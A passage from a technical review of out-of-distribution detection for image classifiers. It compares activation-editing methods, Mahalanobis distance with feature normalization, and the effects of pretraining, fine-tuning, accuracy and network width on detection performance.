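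Editing activations can also fail on convolutional networks with a ReLU. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet where ReAct reached an average AUROC of only 76.5%, plain energy reached 93.5%. That result calls for caution because Djurisic and colleagues list 95.0% for ReAct and 94.6% for energy on a DenseNet from the same source, using six of the eight OOD sets. For both averages to be right, energy would need an AUROC of about 90% on the other two sets, which is plausible, but ReAct would need about 21%. The clipping threshold or another implementation detail is more likely than the network to explain ReAct's low score.

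The ResNet-18 column above is firmer evidence. Pruning alone lowers the score by only half a point there, but SCALE and ASH-S fall 5 and 7 points below energy, even after tuning. Guglielmo and Masana compared the sorted features of ID and OOD images. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the largest features are larger on OOD images, as Sun and colleagues had found. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, OOD images instead have lower peaks and higher small values. Their features are more evenly spread, so the factor tends to boost OOD images rather than ID ones.

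Xu and colleagues derived SCALE from a model in which each feature follows a Gaussian with its negative values set to zero. Their proof requires the ratio of mean to standard deviation to be higher for ID features than for OOD features. Guglielmo and Masana found that this condition fails in three of OpenOOD's four main setups, all of which use ResNets with a ReLU. Non-negative features make the scaling factor meaningful, but they don't guarantee that it is larger for ID images.

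### Fitting the edit to the network

Instead of fixing a rule in advance, Zhao and colleagues learn one from each network. They describe an edit f by the multiplier it applies to a feature of value z:

θ(z) = f(z)/z

For ReAct, θ is 1 for feature values z up to the cut-off c, and c/z above it. For VRA-P, θ is 0 for small values. To find a good θ, the team divides the range of feature values into K = 100 equal intervals. For each image, Iₖ is the sum of the contributions wᵢzᵢ from features whose values lie in interval k. If θ is constant within each interval, the edited maximum logit is Σₖ θₖIₖ.

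When OOD examples are available, the best θ maximizes the average difference in this sum between ID and OOD images. The length of θ must be fixed at √K, because otherwise scaling θ up would increase the difference without separating the images any better. On ResNet-50, with iNaturalist as the OOD set, the solution looks much like the curves of ReAct and VRA-P, so those hand-designed rules were close to a good solution for that network.

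An operator usually has no OOD examples, so the team drops the OOD term. The solution is then

θ* = √K · E[I] / ‖E[I]‖

where E[I] is the average vector of contributions over the ID training images. If there were three intervals with average contributions of −1, 4 and 2, θ* would be (−0.38, 1.51, 0.76). The rule flips the sign of values that usually count against the predicted class and strengthens those that contribute most. An interval of negative features gets a positive multiplier if those features tend to support the predicted class, whereas pruning would set it to zero.

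The argument for dropping the OOD term is that near-OOD images have contributions in almost the same proportions as ID images, while far-OOD images have smaller contributions overall. On ResNet-50, dropping the term lowers AUROC by less than half a point on seven of eight OOD sets. On the eighth, ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen to fool classifiers, AUROC falls from 70.2% to 59.3%.

On the ImageNet ViT, the fitted rule raises AUROC from 72.6% for the maximum logit to 82.6%, but FPR95 stays at 69.3%, so an operator using the usual threshold would see no benefit. On ResNet-50, the fitted rule has an AUROC of 88.1%, about 2 points below ASH-S, and an FPR95 of 41.8%, about 7 points higher. A shaping rule derived from information theory later achieved the lowest FPR95 of the methods compared on both of the benchmark's ViTs (*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution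 Detection*, 2025).

Guglielmo and Masana's method, RAS, discards an image's feature values and keeps only their order. It replaces the largest value with the average largest value on ID images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on, so every image ends up with the same set of values. RAS needs no tuning and reaches 81.5% on the ViT and 84.9% on ConvNeXt-B. On ResNet-50 it reaches 86.6%, almost 4 points below SCALE.

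The newest method appears to avoid this sacrifice on ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues add a penalty to their repaired SCALE, based on the share of contributions that lower the predicted class's logit. This share tends to be higher for OOD images. The full method reaches 90.7% on ResNet-50 and 82.9% on the ViT, and averages 85.8% over ten networks, compared with 84.7% for Zhao and colleagues' rule. MSP, which doesn't edit activations, reaches 80.6% on the same ViT. The repairs therefore fix the failure on the ViT, but the gain over MSP is modest and much smaller than the gain that made these methods popular on ResNet-50.

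### Scoring the features without editing them

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, also found that ASH failed on a ViT, with an AUROC of 36.8%, while ReAct reached 81.8%. They attribute the failure to a lack of sparsity, because ASH relies on most features being close to zero and LayerNorm spreads the values more widely. Their description of transformer features as "uniformly distributed" is too strong, given the extreme values that Kim and colleagues found, but the contrast they draw with ResNet-50 is valid.

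Their own detector, CORE, leaves the features as they are and splits the vector h in two. If w is the weight vector of the predicted class, then

h∥ = (h·w / ‖w‖²) w  and  h⊥ = h − h∥

Again leaving aside b, the predicted class's logit depends only on the first part, h∥, and not on the residual, h⊥. For each class, CORE stores the average direction of the training images' residuals. It then measures the cosine between a new image's residual and the stored direction for its predicted class, puts this cosine and the energy score on a common scale, and adds them.

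If the predicted class has weight vector w = (1, 0), two images with features (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have a logit of 3 for that class. If the residuals of that class usually point towards (0, 1), the cosine is 1 for the first image and −1 for the second. CORE does not discard features for being small or negative, so it avoids the problem that pruning causes in ASH.

On the ViT, energy alone has an AUROC of 79.3%, the cosine alone 82.3%, and their sum 84.3%. CORE also leads on a Swin (90.7%) and ties with SCALE on ResNet-50 (86.7%). Yang and colleagues argue that the two parts fail independently because h∥ and h⊥ are at right angles. The right angle alone does not guarantee independence, and the energy score also uses the logits of the other classes, which can depend on h⊥. The measured correlation between the two scores on ID images is below 0.1 on both transformers, but 0.49 on a WideResNet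 trained on CIFAR-100.

Other detectors sometimes beat CORE. On that WideResNet, ComboOOD, which combines Mahalanobis distance with nearest neighbours, reaches 85.1% and CORE 80.8%. On the ViT, ReAct has a lower FPR95 than CORE, at 57.7% compared with 61.8%. In the main ImageNet comparison, every detector used only about 1% of the training images for calibration, which suits CORE because estimating an average direction takes little data. With the full training set, KNN's AUROC on the ViT rises from 44.8% to 77.8% and ComboOOD's from 71.2% to 83.7%. CORE then reaches 85.1%, only 0.3 points ahead of Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length one.

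## Why does Mahalanobis distance suit some pretrained networks and not others?

The main known reason is that feature vectors on many networks vary in length far more than the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance assumes. The distance then partly reflects how long a vector is instead of how familiar the image is. Pretraining data and fine-tuning settings also affect how well the detector works, even among networks with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy. Scaling every feature vector to length one, a step KNN already includes, improves detection on most networks but does not remove the differences between them.

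### One architecture, trained in many ways

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, tested detectors on 296 ViTs that classify ImageNet. Of these, 222 had been pretrained on either ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K, then trained further (fine-tuned) on ImageNet-1K. The other 74 came from CLIP, which learns to match each image's vector with its caption's vector. These had been given a linear head and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, so the results do not cover zero-shot CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with text.

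With ImageNet-21K pretraining, Mahalanobis distance gave the lowest FPR95 on NINCO in the study. Detailed results are available for 54 of these networks, and Mahalanobis distance beat the maximum logit on all of them. Its FPR95 ranged from 28.5% to 52.3%, compared with 43.3% to 61.7% for the maximum logit. With ImageNet-1K alone, Mahalanobis distance could still beat the logit-based detectors, and relative Mahalanobis distance did slightly better still. With CLIP pretraining, feature-based detectors commonly had an FPR95 above 90%, and the maximum logit did best.

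The CLIP result may not hold for other CLIP-pretrained networks, because all 74 networks started from the same pretrained checkpoint. The same two researchers later tested three other CLIP-pretrained ViTs in *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), where plain Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 33.5% to 57.2% on NINCO. Those three had an extra round of pretraining on labelled images, but this does not explain the whole difference. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, measured 47.6% on a CLIP-pretrained ViT without that extra round.

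Fine-tuning matters most on the synthetic unit tests. The 54 networes come from 27 ImageNet-21K checkpoints, each fine-tuned once with a learning rate of 0.01 and once with 0.03. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. The checkpoints also differ in weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during pretraining. The next table shows the average published results for Mahalanobis distance, in percent.

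| Weight decay | Learning rate | Networks | Accuracy | FPR95, NINCO | FPR95, unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14 | 83.3 | 33.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 14 | 82.7 | 37.9 | 51.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 13 | 83.1 | 36.4 | 24.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 13 | 83.1 | 38.0 | 57.6 |

At the lower learning rate, 19 of the 27 networks accept at most 1% of the synthetic images, and the eight exceptions all had the lower weight decay. At the higher learning rate, every network accepts between 27.5% and 83.1%. For one checkpoint, accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. Its accuracy is 82.4% at the lower rate and 82.5% at the higher one, but its FPR95 on the unit tests rises from zero to 47.1%, and it fails 15 of the 17 tests.

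The maximum logit accepts at most 2.3% of the synthetic images on each of the 54 networks. The logits are computed from the penultimate features, so those features must still contain enough information to reject the images.

Müller and Hein recommend pretraining on ImageNet-21K with the larger weight decay, choosing the checkpoint with the best pretraining accuracy, and fine-tuning it with the smaller learning rate. They base this advice on two values of each setting and one architecture. It also doesn't help an operator who must use a network someone else has already fine-tuned.

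### How a short feature vector can look normal

*Mahalanobis++* proposes a mechanism, starting with the example of a SwinV2 pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The SwinV2 is more accurate than a similarly pretrained ViT (87.1% compared with 84.5%), but Mahalanobis distance accepts 58.2% of NINCO images on the SwinV2 and only 31.3% on the ViT.

The Gaussian model makes a prediction about length that can be checked. If the features of a class have mean μ and covariance C, their squared length should usually be close to

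trace(C) + ‖μ‖²

where the trace is the sum of the variances. With hundreds of features, random deviations above and below their expected size largely cancel, so images of one class should have vectors of almost the same length. When Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the Gaussians fitted to the SwinV2, the lengths did vary little. The real features varied strongly, both within and between classes, and some were extremely long. Images with longer vectors also tended to get larger Mahalanobis distances, whether they were ID or OOD.

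To see why this is harmful, suppose a network has 768 features that fit the Gaussian model exactly. Along each of 768 independent directions, an ID image's squared deviation from its class mean, divided by the variance, averages 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of these 768 values, so it averages 768, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is about 834.

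Now suppose an all-zero feature vector lies at a squared distance of 300 from the nearest class mean. The detector then rates it as more typical than practically any real image. The Gaussian model would almost never produce a point so close to a class mean, but the detector flags only distances that are too large.

Shortening an ordinary OOD vector has a similar effect. Suppose the vector is at right angles to the class mean and has a squared length of 600 in the same units. Its squared distance from the mean is 600 + 300 = 900, so the detector rejects it. Halving the vector's length cuts its squared length to 150 and the squared distance to 150 + 300 = 450, so the detector accepts it.

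Müller and Hein did this with the SwinV2's real features. They multiplied the feature vectors of all the NINCO images by the same factor and left the ImageNet vectors unchanged. The detector accepted none of the NINCO images at a factor of 2 and all of them at factors from about 0.5 down to zero.

Short vectors also occur without any manipulation. The team found that noise and other synthetic images give fairly short vectors on most of the networks they examined. They suggest that an all-black image, for example, varies so little that it produces only weak activity in the network. This would explain how a detector can reject difficult photographs but accept an all-black image.

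Short vectors explain the NINCO results less completely, because natural OOD photographs often have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images. The threshold probably matters there too, because ID images with long vectors also get large distances. Accepting 95% of ID images therefore requires a loose threshold, which also accepts more OOD images. The ID images that the SwinV2 detector wrongly rejects fit this explanation. They come from only 634 of the 1,000 classes, which suggests that images from some classes are much more likely than others to exceed the threshold.

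### Two repairs

Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, was an earlier attempt to improve the score. With μ₀ and C₀ as the mean and covariance of all the training features together, the full score is

RelMaha(x) = −minᵢ [(h − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μᵢ) − (h − μ₀)ᵀ C₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀)]

The idea is to compare how well an image fits a particular class with how well it fits the training set as a whole.

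Suppose features vary within each class with a variance of 1 in some direction, and an image deviates by 3 from both its class mean and the overall mean. If all classes have the same mean in this direction, the overall variance is also 1, so the direction contributes 9/1 − 9/1 = 0 to the relative score. If the class means vary with a variance of 8, the overall variance is 9, and the direction contributes 9/1 − 9/9 = 8. The relative score therefore gives most weight to directions that distinguish the classes. This should help with near-OOD images, but a far-OOD image may be unusual mainly in the directions that cancel.

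*Mahalanobis++* uses a simpler fix. It scales every feature vector to length one before estimating the class means and the covariance, and scales each test vector the same way. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so an image can no longer look normal merely because its vector is short. Scaling the vectors before computing the relative score gives relative Mahalanobis++.

Scaling also brings the features closer to the Gaussian model, though the fit is still far from perfect. Features on a sphere can't be exactly Gaussian, but in the directions the team plotted, the SwinV2's features had fewer extreme values after scaling. The classes also came closer to sharing one covariance. The team averaged, over all directions, the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance. Scaling reduced this average from 0.26 to 0.12 on the SwinV2. The square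 roots of these values give a typical difference of about 51% before scaling and about 35% after.

Müller and Hein tested the repair on 44 ImageNet networks, including ViTs, Swins, ConvNeXts, ResNets, EfficientNets and an MLP-Mixer. The table gives average FPR95 in percent on OpenOOD's five datasets.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.6 | 44.0 | 52.7 |
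| ViM | 62.7 | 28.1 | 41.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 62.5 | 29.1 | 42.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.8 | 30.5 | 41.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.9 | 23.0 | 34.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 53.3 | 29.3 | 38.9 |

As expected, the relative score improves on the plain score for near-OOD images and does slightly worse on far-OOD images. After scaling, the relative score has no advantage on average, even for near-OOD images. Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR95 of all the detectors on 30 of the 44 networks, and relative Mahalanobis++ had the lowest on six. The order can differ on other data, since relative Mahalanobis++ was the steadier of the two on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

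Mahalanobis++ often helped most on the networks where the plain score did worst. On NINCO, it lowered FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3% on the SwinV2, and from 98.3% to 59.6% on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which compares the directions of feature vectors and ignores their lengths. The lowest FPR95 on NINCO was 18.4%, on a large ConvNeXtV2. Mahalanobis++ also did better than the plain score on all eight CIFAR-100 networks in the main comparison, lowering average FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1%.

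Others have since adopted the method. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) uses scaled features to find anomalies in tissue images, and measures the distance to the predicted class instead of the nearest one.

### Networks that did not need the repair

Scaling raised the average FPR95 on three of the 44 networks. On a ResNet-50, it rose from 49.5% to 52.0%, although the result on NINCO alone improved. The other two networks were ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K and trained with "augreg", a carefully tuned combination of augmentation and regularization. Their average FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% for the base-size model and from 21.0% to 23.9% for the large one.

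Bitterwolf and colleagues had obtained their best results with a ViT of this kind. The base-size augreg ViT's feature vectors all have similar lengths, and length has no visible relation to the Mahalanobis distance. The measure of difference between class variances is 0.05 before and after scaling, so scaling had little to correct. The small loss from scaling suggests that length carried some useful information on these networks.

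A fourth network shows how fragile this advantage is. Its developers started from the same ImageNet-21K checkpoint as the base-size augreg ViT but fine-tuned it with a different learning rate and different augmentations. The fourth network is more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%), but its feature lengths vary much more, and plain Mahalanobis distance accepts 69.8% of NINCO images, compared with 31.3% for the augreg ViT. The two networks have the same architecture and pretraining, so fine-tuning must account for the difference. Scaling the features reduces the gap from 38.5 points to 10.2, with acceptance rates of 45.9% for the fourth network and 35.7% for the augreg ViT.

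Scaling also made the relative score worse on five of the 44 networks, mostly by small amounts on the two augreg ViTs and by large amounts on three ResNets. On ResNet-152, average FPR95 rose from 51.8% to 64.7%. Adding "++" to a Mahalanobis score can therefore make detection worse on an ordinary ResNet.

### Does scaling remove the dependence on pretraining?

Scaling makes the benefit of pretraining more even but does not remove it. The next table uses results from *Mahalanobis++* to compare the FPR95 (in percent) on NINCO of base-size networks with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining.

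| Network | Plain, without | Plain, with | Scaled, without | Scaled, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (augreg) | 62.9 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 35.7 |
| SwinV2 | 63.3 | 58.2 | 52.2 | 31.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 64.6 | 48.7 | 50.5 | 28.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 58.9 | 30.3 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| DeiT3 | 63.7 | 52.5 | 57.2 | 38.8 |

With the plain score, pretraining reduces FPR95 by between 5 points (SwinV2) and 32 points (ViT). With scaled features, it reduces FPR95 by 18 to 26 points on all five networks. This suggests that pretraining improved the SwinV2's features almost as much as the ViT's, but that variation in feature length hid most of the improvement. Over all ten matched pairs in the study, which include smaller and larger networks, the average reduction is 16.9 points with the plain score and 19.1 with the scaled one. As before, the pairs are not perfect controls.

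The unit tests show the same dependence. Müller and Hein report the number of failed tests for 39 of the networks. Only four pass every test with plain Mahalanobis distance, while 19 do with scaled features. Of those 19, 17 had pretraining on data beyond ImageNet-1K. Only two of the 18 networks without such pretraining pass every test, even with scaled features, and one ConvNeXt still fails 15 of the 17 tests. Short vectors therefore can't be the only reason that synthetic images look normal.

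Janiak and colleagues question whether length one is the right choice for every network. They use a more general scaling,

φ(h) = h / ‖h‖^β

where β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 gives it length one. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 4 and 16 become vectors of length 2 and 4, so the difference in length shrinks but does not disappear. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD sets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length.

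The choice of β made little difference on average. Over 21 transformers and five OOD sets, average FPR95 was 40.4% with no scaling (β = 0), 37.6% with scaling to length one (β = 1), and 37.2% when β was chosen for each network from ID data alone. Scaling to length one did worse than no scaling on four of the 21 networks, including both augreg ViTs and a large EVA02 that improved with scaling in *Mahalanobis++*. The two studies report different accuracies for the same weights (84.8% and 90.1% for this EVA02), so they probably prepared the images differently, and their figures are not directly comparable.

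In the same experiments, the effect of the relative score also depended on pretraining. On NINCO, it reduced FPR95 from 64.1% to 45.1% for a ViT trained on ImageNet-21K and not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. For DINOv2, it raised FPR95 from 42.4% to 57.7%.

### What is still unexplained

No one has yet explained why weight decay and learning rate have such large effects. Müller and Hein suggested in 2024 that a larger weight decay helps organize the features during pretraining, and that a small learning rate preserves this organization during fine-tuning. Their results before fine-tuning partly support this. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance already had an average FPR95 of 51% on the checkpoints with the larger weight decay, compared with 70% on the others. But before fine-tuning, all the checkpoints did badly on the synthetic images in the unit tests, whatever their weight decay. Fine-tuning must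 therefore create the good behaviour on these images, and the larger learning rate prevents or undoes this, so a small learning rate can't simply be preserving what pretraining produced.

The length of the feature vector is a plausible link between these settings and the detector's failures, but neither study by the two researchers measures it across the 54 networks. In a ViT, the final LayerNorm gives every vector the same length, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Differences in length can arise only from this scaling and shifting, so tracking the learned values during fine-tuning could help find the cause.

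Feature length also does not seem to explain the failures on the 74 CLIP networks. KNN and cosine similarity, which compares the direction of an image's feature vector with those of the class means, both ignore length, and neither worked well there. The directions of the features must therefore have separated familiar from unfamiliar images poorly. Müller and Hein suspected that CLIP's training, which is based on cosine similarity, gives the features a different structure. But the better results on later CLIP networks suggest that the particular checkpoint or its fine-tuning was at least partly responsible.

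## Do larger or more accurate networks detect better?

More accurate networks tend to detect out-of-distribution inputs better when the score is computed from the logits or probabilities. The link is much weaker among the most accurate networks, and the main studies supporting it did not test post-hoc detectors that use features. Network size predicts detection performance less reliably than accuracy does, because a larger network can improve one detector's results and worsen another's.

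Accuracy is the share of ID test images that a network labels correctly. Capacity is the range of functions that the network could fit, and researchers usually measure it by the number of parameters or layer width. The two often rise together, but a large network trained on too few images can have poor accuracy.

### Why accuracy should help

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case that a good classifier is a good detector. Open-set recognition means classifying images of known classes while flagging images of unknown ones. The link may seem surprising, because a strong classifier's features could fit the training classes too closely to work well for this task.

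Their argument for the opposite view relies on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it correctly labels 80% of the images to which it assigns a probability of 0.8. With unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest when the classifier is perfectly calibrated. A network with a lower test error is presumably closer to that ideal, so its low probabilities should be a more reliable sign that an input is out-of-distribution.

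Calibration concerns only ID images and puts no limit on the probabilities a network gives images from new classes. It doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every image a probability of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC as a detector is 50%.

There is also a simpler reason to expect a link. If a is the accuracy, AUROC splits exactly into two parts:

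AUROC = a · A₁ + (1 − a) · A₂

Here A₁ is the chance that a correctly classified ID image scores higher than an OOD image, and A₂ is the same chance for a misclassified ID image. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so A₂ is usually lower than A₁. If A₁ is 90% and A₂ is 50%, raising accuracy from 70% to 85% raises AUROC from 78% to 84%, even though the network is no better at separating either group from OOD images.

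### How strong is the correlation?

Vaze and colleagues first trained a small VGG-like network on the standard open-set benchmarks. In one, the network learns six CIFAR-10 classes and the other four serve as unknowns. Across three training methods and several datasets, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. This figure exaggerates the link, because pooling easy and hard datasets would produce a high correlation even if accuracy made no difference within each dataset. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell apart from unfamiliar digits, while both tasks are hard with small photographs of many object types.

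Changing the training gave better evidence. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, the published AUROC for MSP was 57.7%. It rose to 82.7% with longer training, stronger augmentation and label smoothing, which makes the training targets slightly less certain. The best earlier specialized method in the comparison had reached 79.3%. The changes also made the network more accurate, but they may have helped detection in other ways too.

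Vaze and colleagues then compared public ImageNet classifiers from five families: VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet, ViT and MLP-Mixer. They chose two sets of 1,000 unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, one close in meaning to the training classes and one distant. The correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.88 on the close set and 0.63 on the distant one. Among ResNets alone it was at least 0.99 on both, but ResNets usually become more accurate as they become deeper, so this result can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of size. The ViT did not fit the trend, and they point out that its pretraining had included the supposedly unknown classes.

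Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 ImageNet classifiers. They wanted to avoid a benchmark that was unfair to particular networks. The images in ImageNet-O, for example, specifically fool ResNet-50, and every other network in the study does better on them. The team therefore built a separate test for each network:

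1. For each suitable ImageNet-21K class outside ImageNet-1K, average the network's confidence over 150 images.
2. Sort the classes by this average. Higher confidence means that a class is harder to detect.
3. Take groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes at eleven points in the order, from easiest to hardest.
4. Measure AUROC on 50 new images from each class.

With MSP as the score, the rank correlation between accuracy and mean AUROC was 0.65, but it fell to between 0.34 and 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of the networks. Some of this drop is expected, because these networks differ less in accuracy. However, the correlation between OOD detection and how well MSP separates a network's correct ID predictions from its wrong ones was higher in this group. It was between 0.4 and 0.5 over all the networks, and between 0.54 and 0.77 in the top fifth. This measure is therefore more informative than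 accuracy for choosing among several accurate networks, and computing it requires no OOD images.

Accuracy also predicted detection poorly on the hardest classes, where most networks performed close to chance. One of these is the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch, an ImageNet class. Every network in the study labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

### Does the best network stay best under other scores?

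Galil and colleagues repeated the test using the maximum logit, ODIN, and entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities spread over the classes. They rebuilt the groups of classes for each score so that none had an unfair advantage. Their version of ODIN used a temperature of 2 and slightly altered the input, so it was not equivalent to the maximum logit.

Each alternative to MSP helped some networks and harmed others. The maximum logit worsened detection on most networks, but it improved the AUROC of a large ViT (ViT-L/32-384) by 10.6%. ODIN helped most networks and harmed some. Its effect also varied with difficulty, improving the same ViT's AUROC by 0.4% on the easiest classes and by 9% on the hardest. Entropy usually helped, though not at three of the harder difficulty levels. Galil and colleagues tuned ODIN on only seven networks, so its settings may explain some of the losses.

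ViT-L/32-384 was the best network under every score. In this study, a good choice of network carried over to other scores more reliably than a good choice of score carried over to other networks. However, all the scores used logits or probabilities, so this may not hold for detectors such as Mahalanobis distance. Whether ViTs beat every other architecture also depended on the training recipe, even when the amount of training data was similar.

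### What happens when only the width changes?

Across all the networks that Galil and colleagues tested, the number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.45 with AUROC at the middle level of difficulty. Within families, the correlation ranged from 0.94 for Swin to −1.0 for NesT, with ViT at 0.91, Res2Net at −0.85 and Twins at −0.94. Some of these extremes could be due to chance. In a family of three networks, for example, a perfectly reversed order would occur by chance one time in six.

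In double descent, test error falls as a network grows, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can only just fit all its training data. In *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) varied network capacity directly to test whether OOD detection also gets worse near this threshold.

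Their theory covers a simple linear classifier with two classes. It has n training examples with Gaussian inputs, and uses p of the available input variables. The OOD risk measures how far its outputs are from those of an ideal classifier, which is confident on ID inputs and gives OOD inputs a probability near 0.5. Let A be the squared length of the ideal classifier's weights on the variables used, B the squared length on those left out, and σ² the noise in the training targets. The expected risk then lies between two constant multiples of

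- p/(n − p − 1) · (B + σ²) + B, if p ≤ n − 2
- (1 − n/p) · A + n/(p − n − 1) · (B + σ²) + B, if p ≥ n + 2

and is infinite in between. With n = 100, the factor in front of (B + σ²) is about 1 at p = 50, 10 at p = 90 and 98 at p = 98. Beyond the threshold it falls from 100 at p = 102 to about 1 at p = 200. Near p = n, the classifier has barely enough freedom to fit every noisy target exactly, so it needs extreme weights, and these produce extreme outputs on new inputs.

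A small experiment shows the same effect in models with up to 10,000 random features, trained on 1,000 examples. With 1,000 features, the models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for both ID and OOD inputs, and AUROC fell to about 50%.

Ben Ammar and colleagues tested real networks by training a plain convolutional network (CNN), ResNets, ViTs and Swins on CIFAR-10, changing only the width within each architecture. They randomly changed 20% of the training labels to make the effect visible, and repeated each run with five seeds. For ResNet-18, whose standard width is 64, the threshold was at a width of about 10. With logit-based and hybrid detectors, AUROC rose as width increased, dipped near the threshold and rose again. Feature-based detectors did not always follow this curve. On the wide convolutional networks, Mahalanobis distance usually did no better than guessing, probably because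 fitting the wrong labels had spread out the class clusters.

The next table compares the best small network, before the dip, with the widest one. It gives AUROC in percent with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. The accuracy ratio is the wide network's accuracy divided by the small one's.

| Network | Accuracy ratio | MSP, small | MSP, wide | Energy, small | Energy, wide | ViM, small | ViM, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
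| CNN | 0.99 | 74.3 | 72.7 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.08 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 64.6 | 71.5 |
| Swin | 1.07 | 61.9 | 65.4 | 55.5 | 66.9 | 56.0 | 68.9 |
| ViT | 0.89 | 65.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 66.3 |

Accuracy and capacity can affect detection differently, most clearly in the ViT. The wide ViT is 11% less accurate than the small one, and detection with MSP gets worse, but detection with energy and ViM improves. Widening the CNN hardly changes its accuracy, but it lowers the AUROC of the maximum logit from 73.0% to 60.1% when the OOD images are outdoor and indoor scenes from the SUN collection.

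Width also changes the ranking of detectors. Of the three in the table, MSP is the best on the small Swin and the worst on the wide one. The same happens on the ViT, although MSP's lead on the small ViT is within the variation between seeds.

Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that how well features cluster by class explains these results better than accuracy does. They measure the ratio of the spread of features within classes to the spread between classes, and find that detection usually improves when this ratio falls as a network widens. The ratio fell for the ViT, even though its accuracy dropped, and rose slightly for the CNN. The evidence covers only four main architectures, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

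The dip probably matters little in practice. Without the wrong labels, detection levelled off near the threshold instead of dipping. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) also notes that double descent should disappear with measures such as early stopping, and that studies of how vision transformers scale generally do not find it.

### Larger networks on a sorting line

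Newer evidence comes from networks closer to those in use. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) used a prototype industrial sorting machine to collect 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of object, mostly food. For one task, they trained networks on about 9,400 images to recognize seven almond classes. The OOD images were pictures of other foods, pictures of non-food objects such as glass and stones, ordinary photographs, and synthetic patterns.

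The table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over these four kinds of OOD image and three training runs. ATS is a detector that uses activations from intermediate layers to adjust the softmax temperature for each image.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Pretrained | GRAM | ATS | ViM | KNN | SCALE | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-P | 9.0 | no | 14.4 | 26.4 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 79.4 | 85.2 |
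| ConvNeXt-P | 9.0 | yes | 19.4 | 21.2 | 17.5 | 34.2 | 46.4 | 49.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | yes | 20.9 | 23.0 | 12.6 | 27.8 | 60.9 | 49.4 |
| ViT-S | 22.1 | yes | 13.6 | 24.8 | 33.1 | 54.7 | 41.4 | 66.3 |
| ViT-B | 86.6 | yes | 15.5 | 33.9 | 28.4 | 47.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |

Among the pretrained networks, ViM and KNN do better on the larger network in each pair, while SCALE does much worse. MSP is 17 points worse on the larger ViT and unchanged on the larger ConvNeXt. Most of SCALE's decline on the larger ViT comes from ordinary photographs, where its FPR95 rises from 16.1% to 78.4%. Its FPR95 on other foods barely changes.

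The networks in these pairs differ in more than size. The larger ConvNeXt had more varied pretraining data, and the two ViTs had different fine-tuning recipes before the almond training. Pretraining alone can have a larger effect than any change of size in the table. On ConvNeXt-P, it lowers ViM's FPR95 by 34 points but raises GRAM's by 5. Krumpl and colleagues warn that familiarity may inflate some of the gains, because ImageNet supplied both pretraining images and some of the OOD photographs. But ViM's FPR95 also falls from 84.1% to 30.7% on other foods, which familiarity with those photographs can't explain.

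The dataset also provides evidence against the calibration argument. On all four of its classification tasks, a ResNet-18 and a compact transformer were at least 93% accurate, and their probabilities differed from their accuracy by less than 5 points on average. MSP still accepted 62.3% of the OOD images at the usual threshold.

### Separating accuracy from everything else

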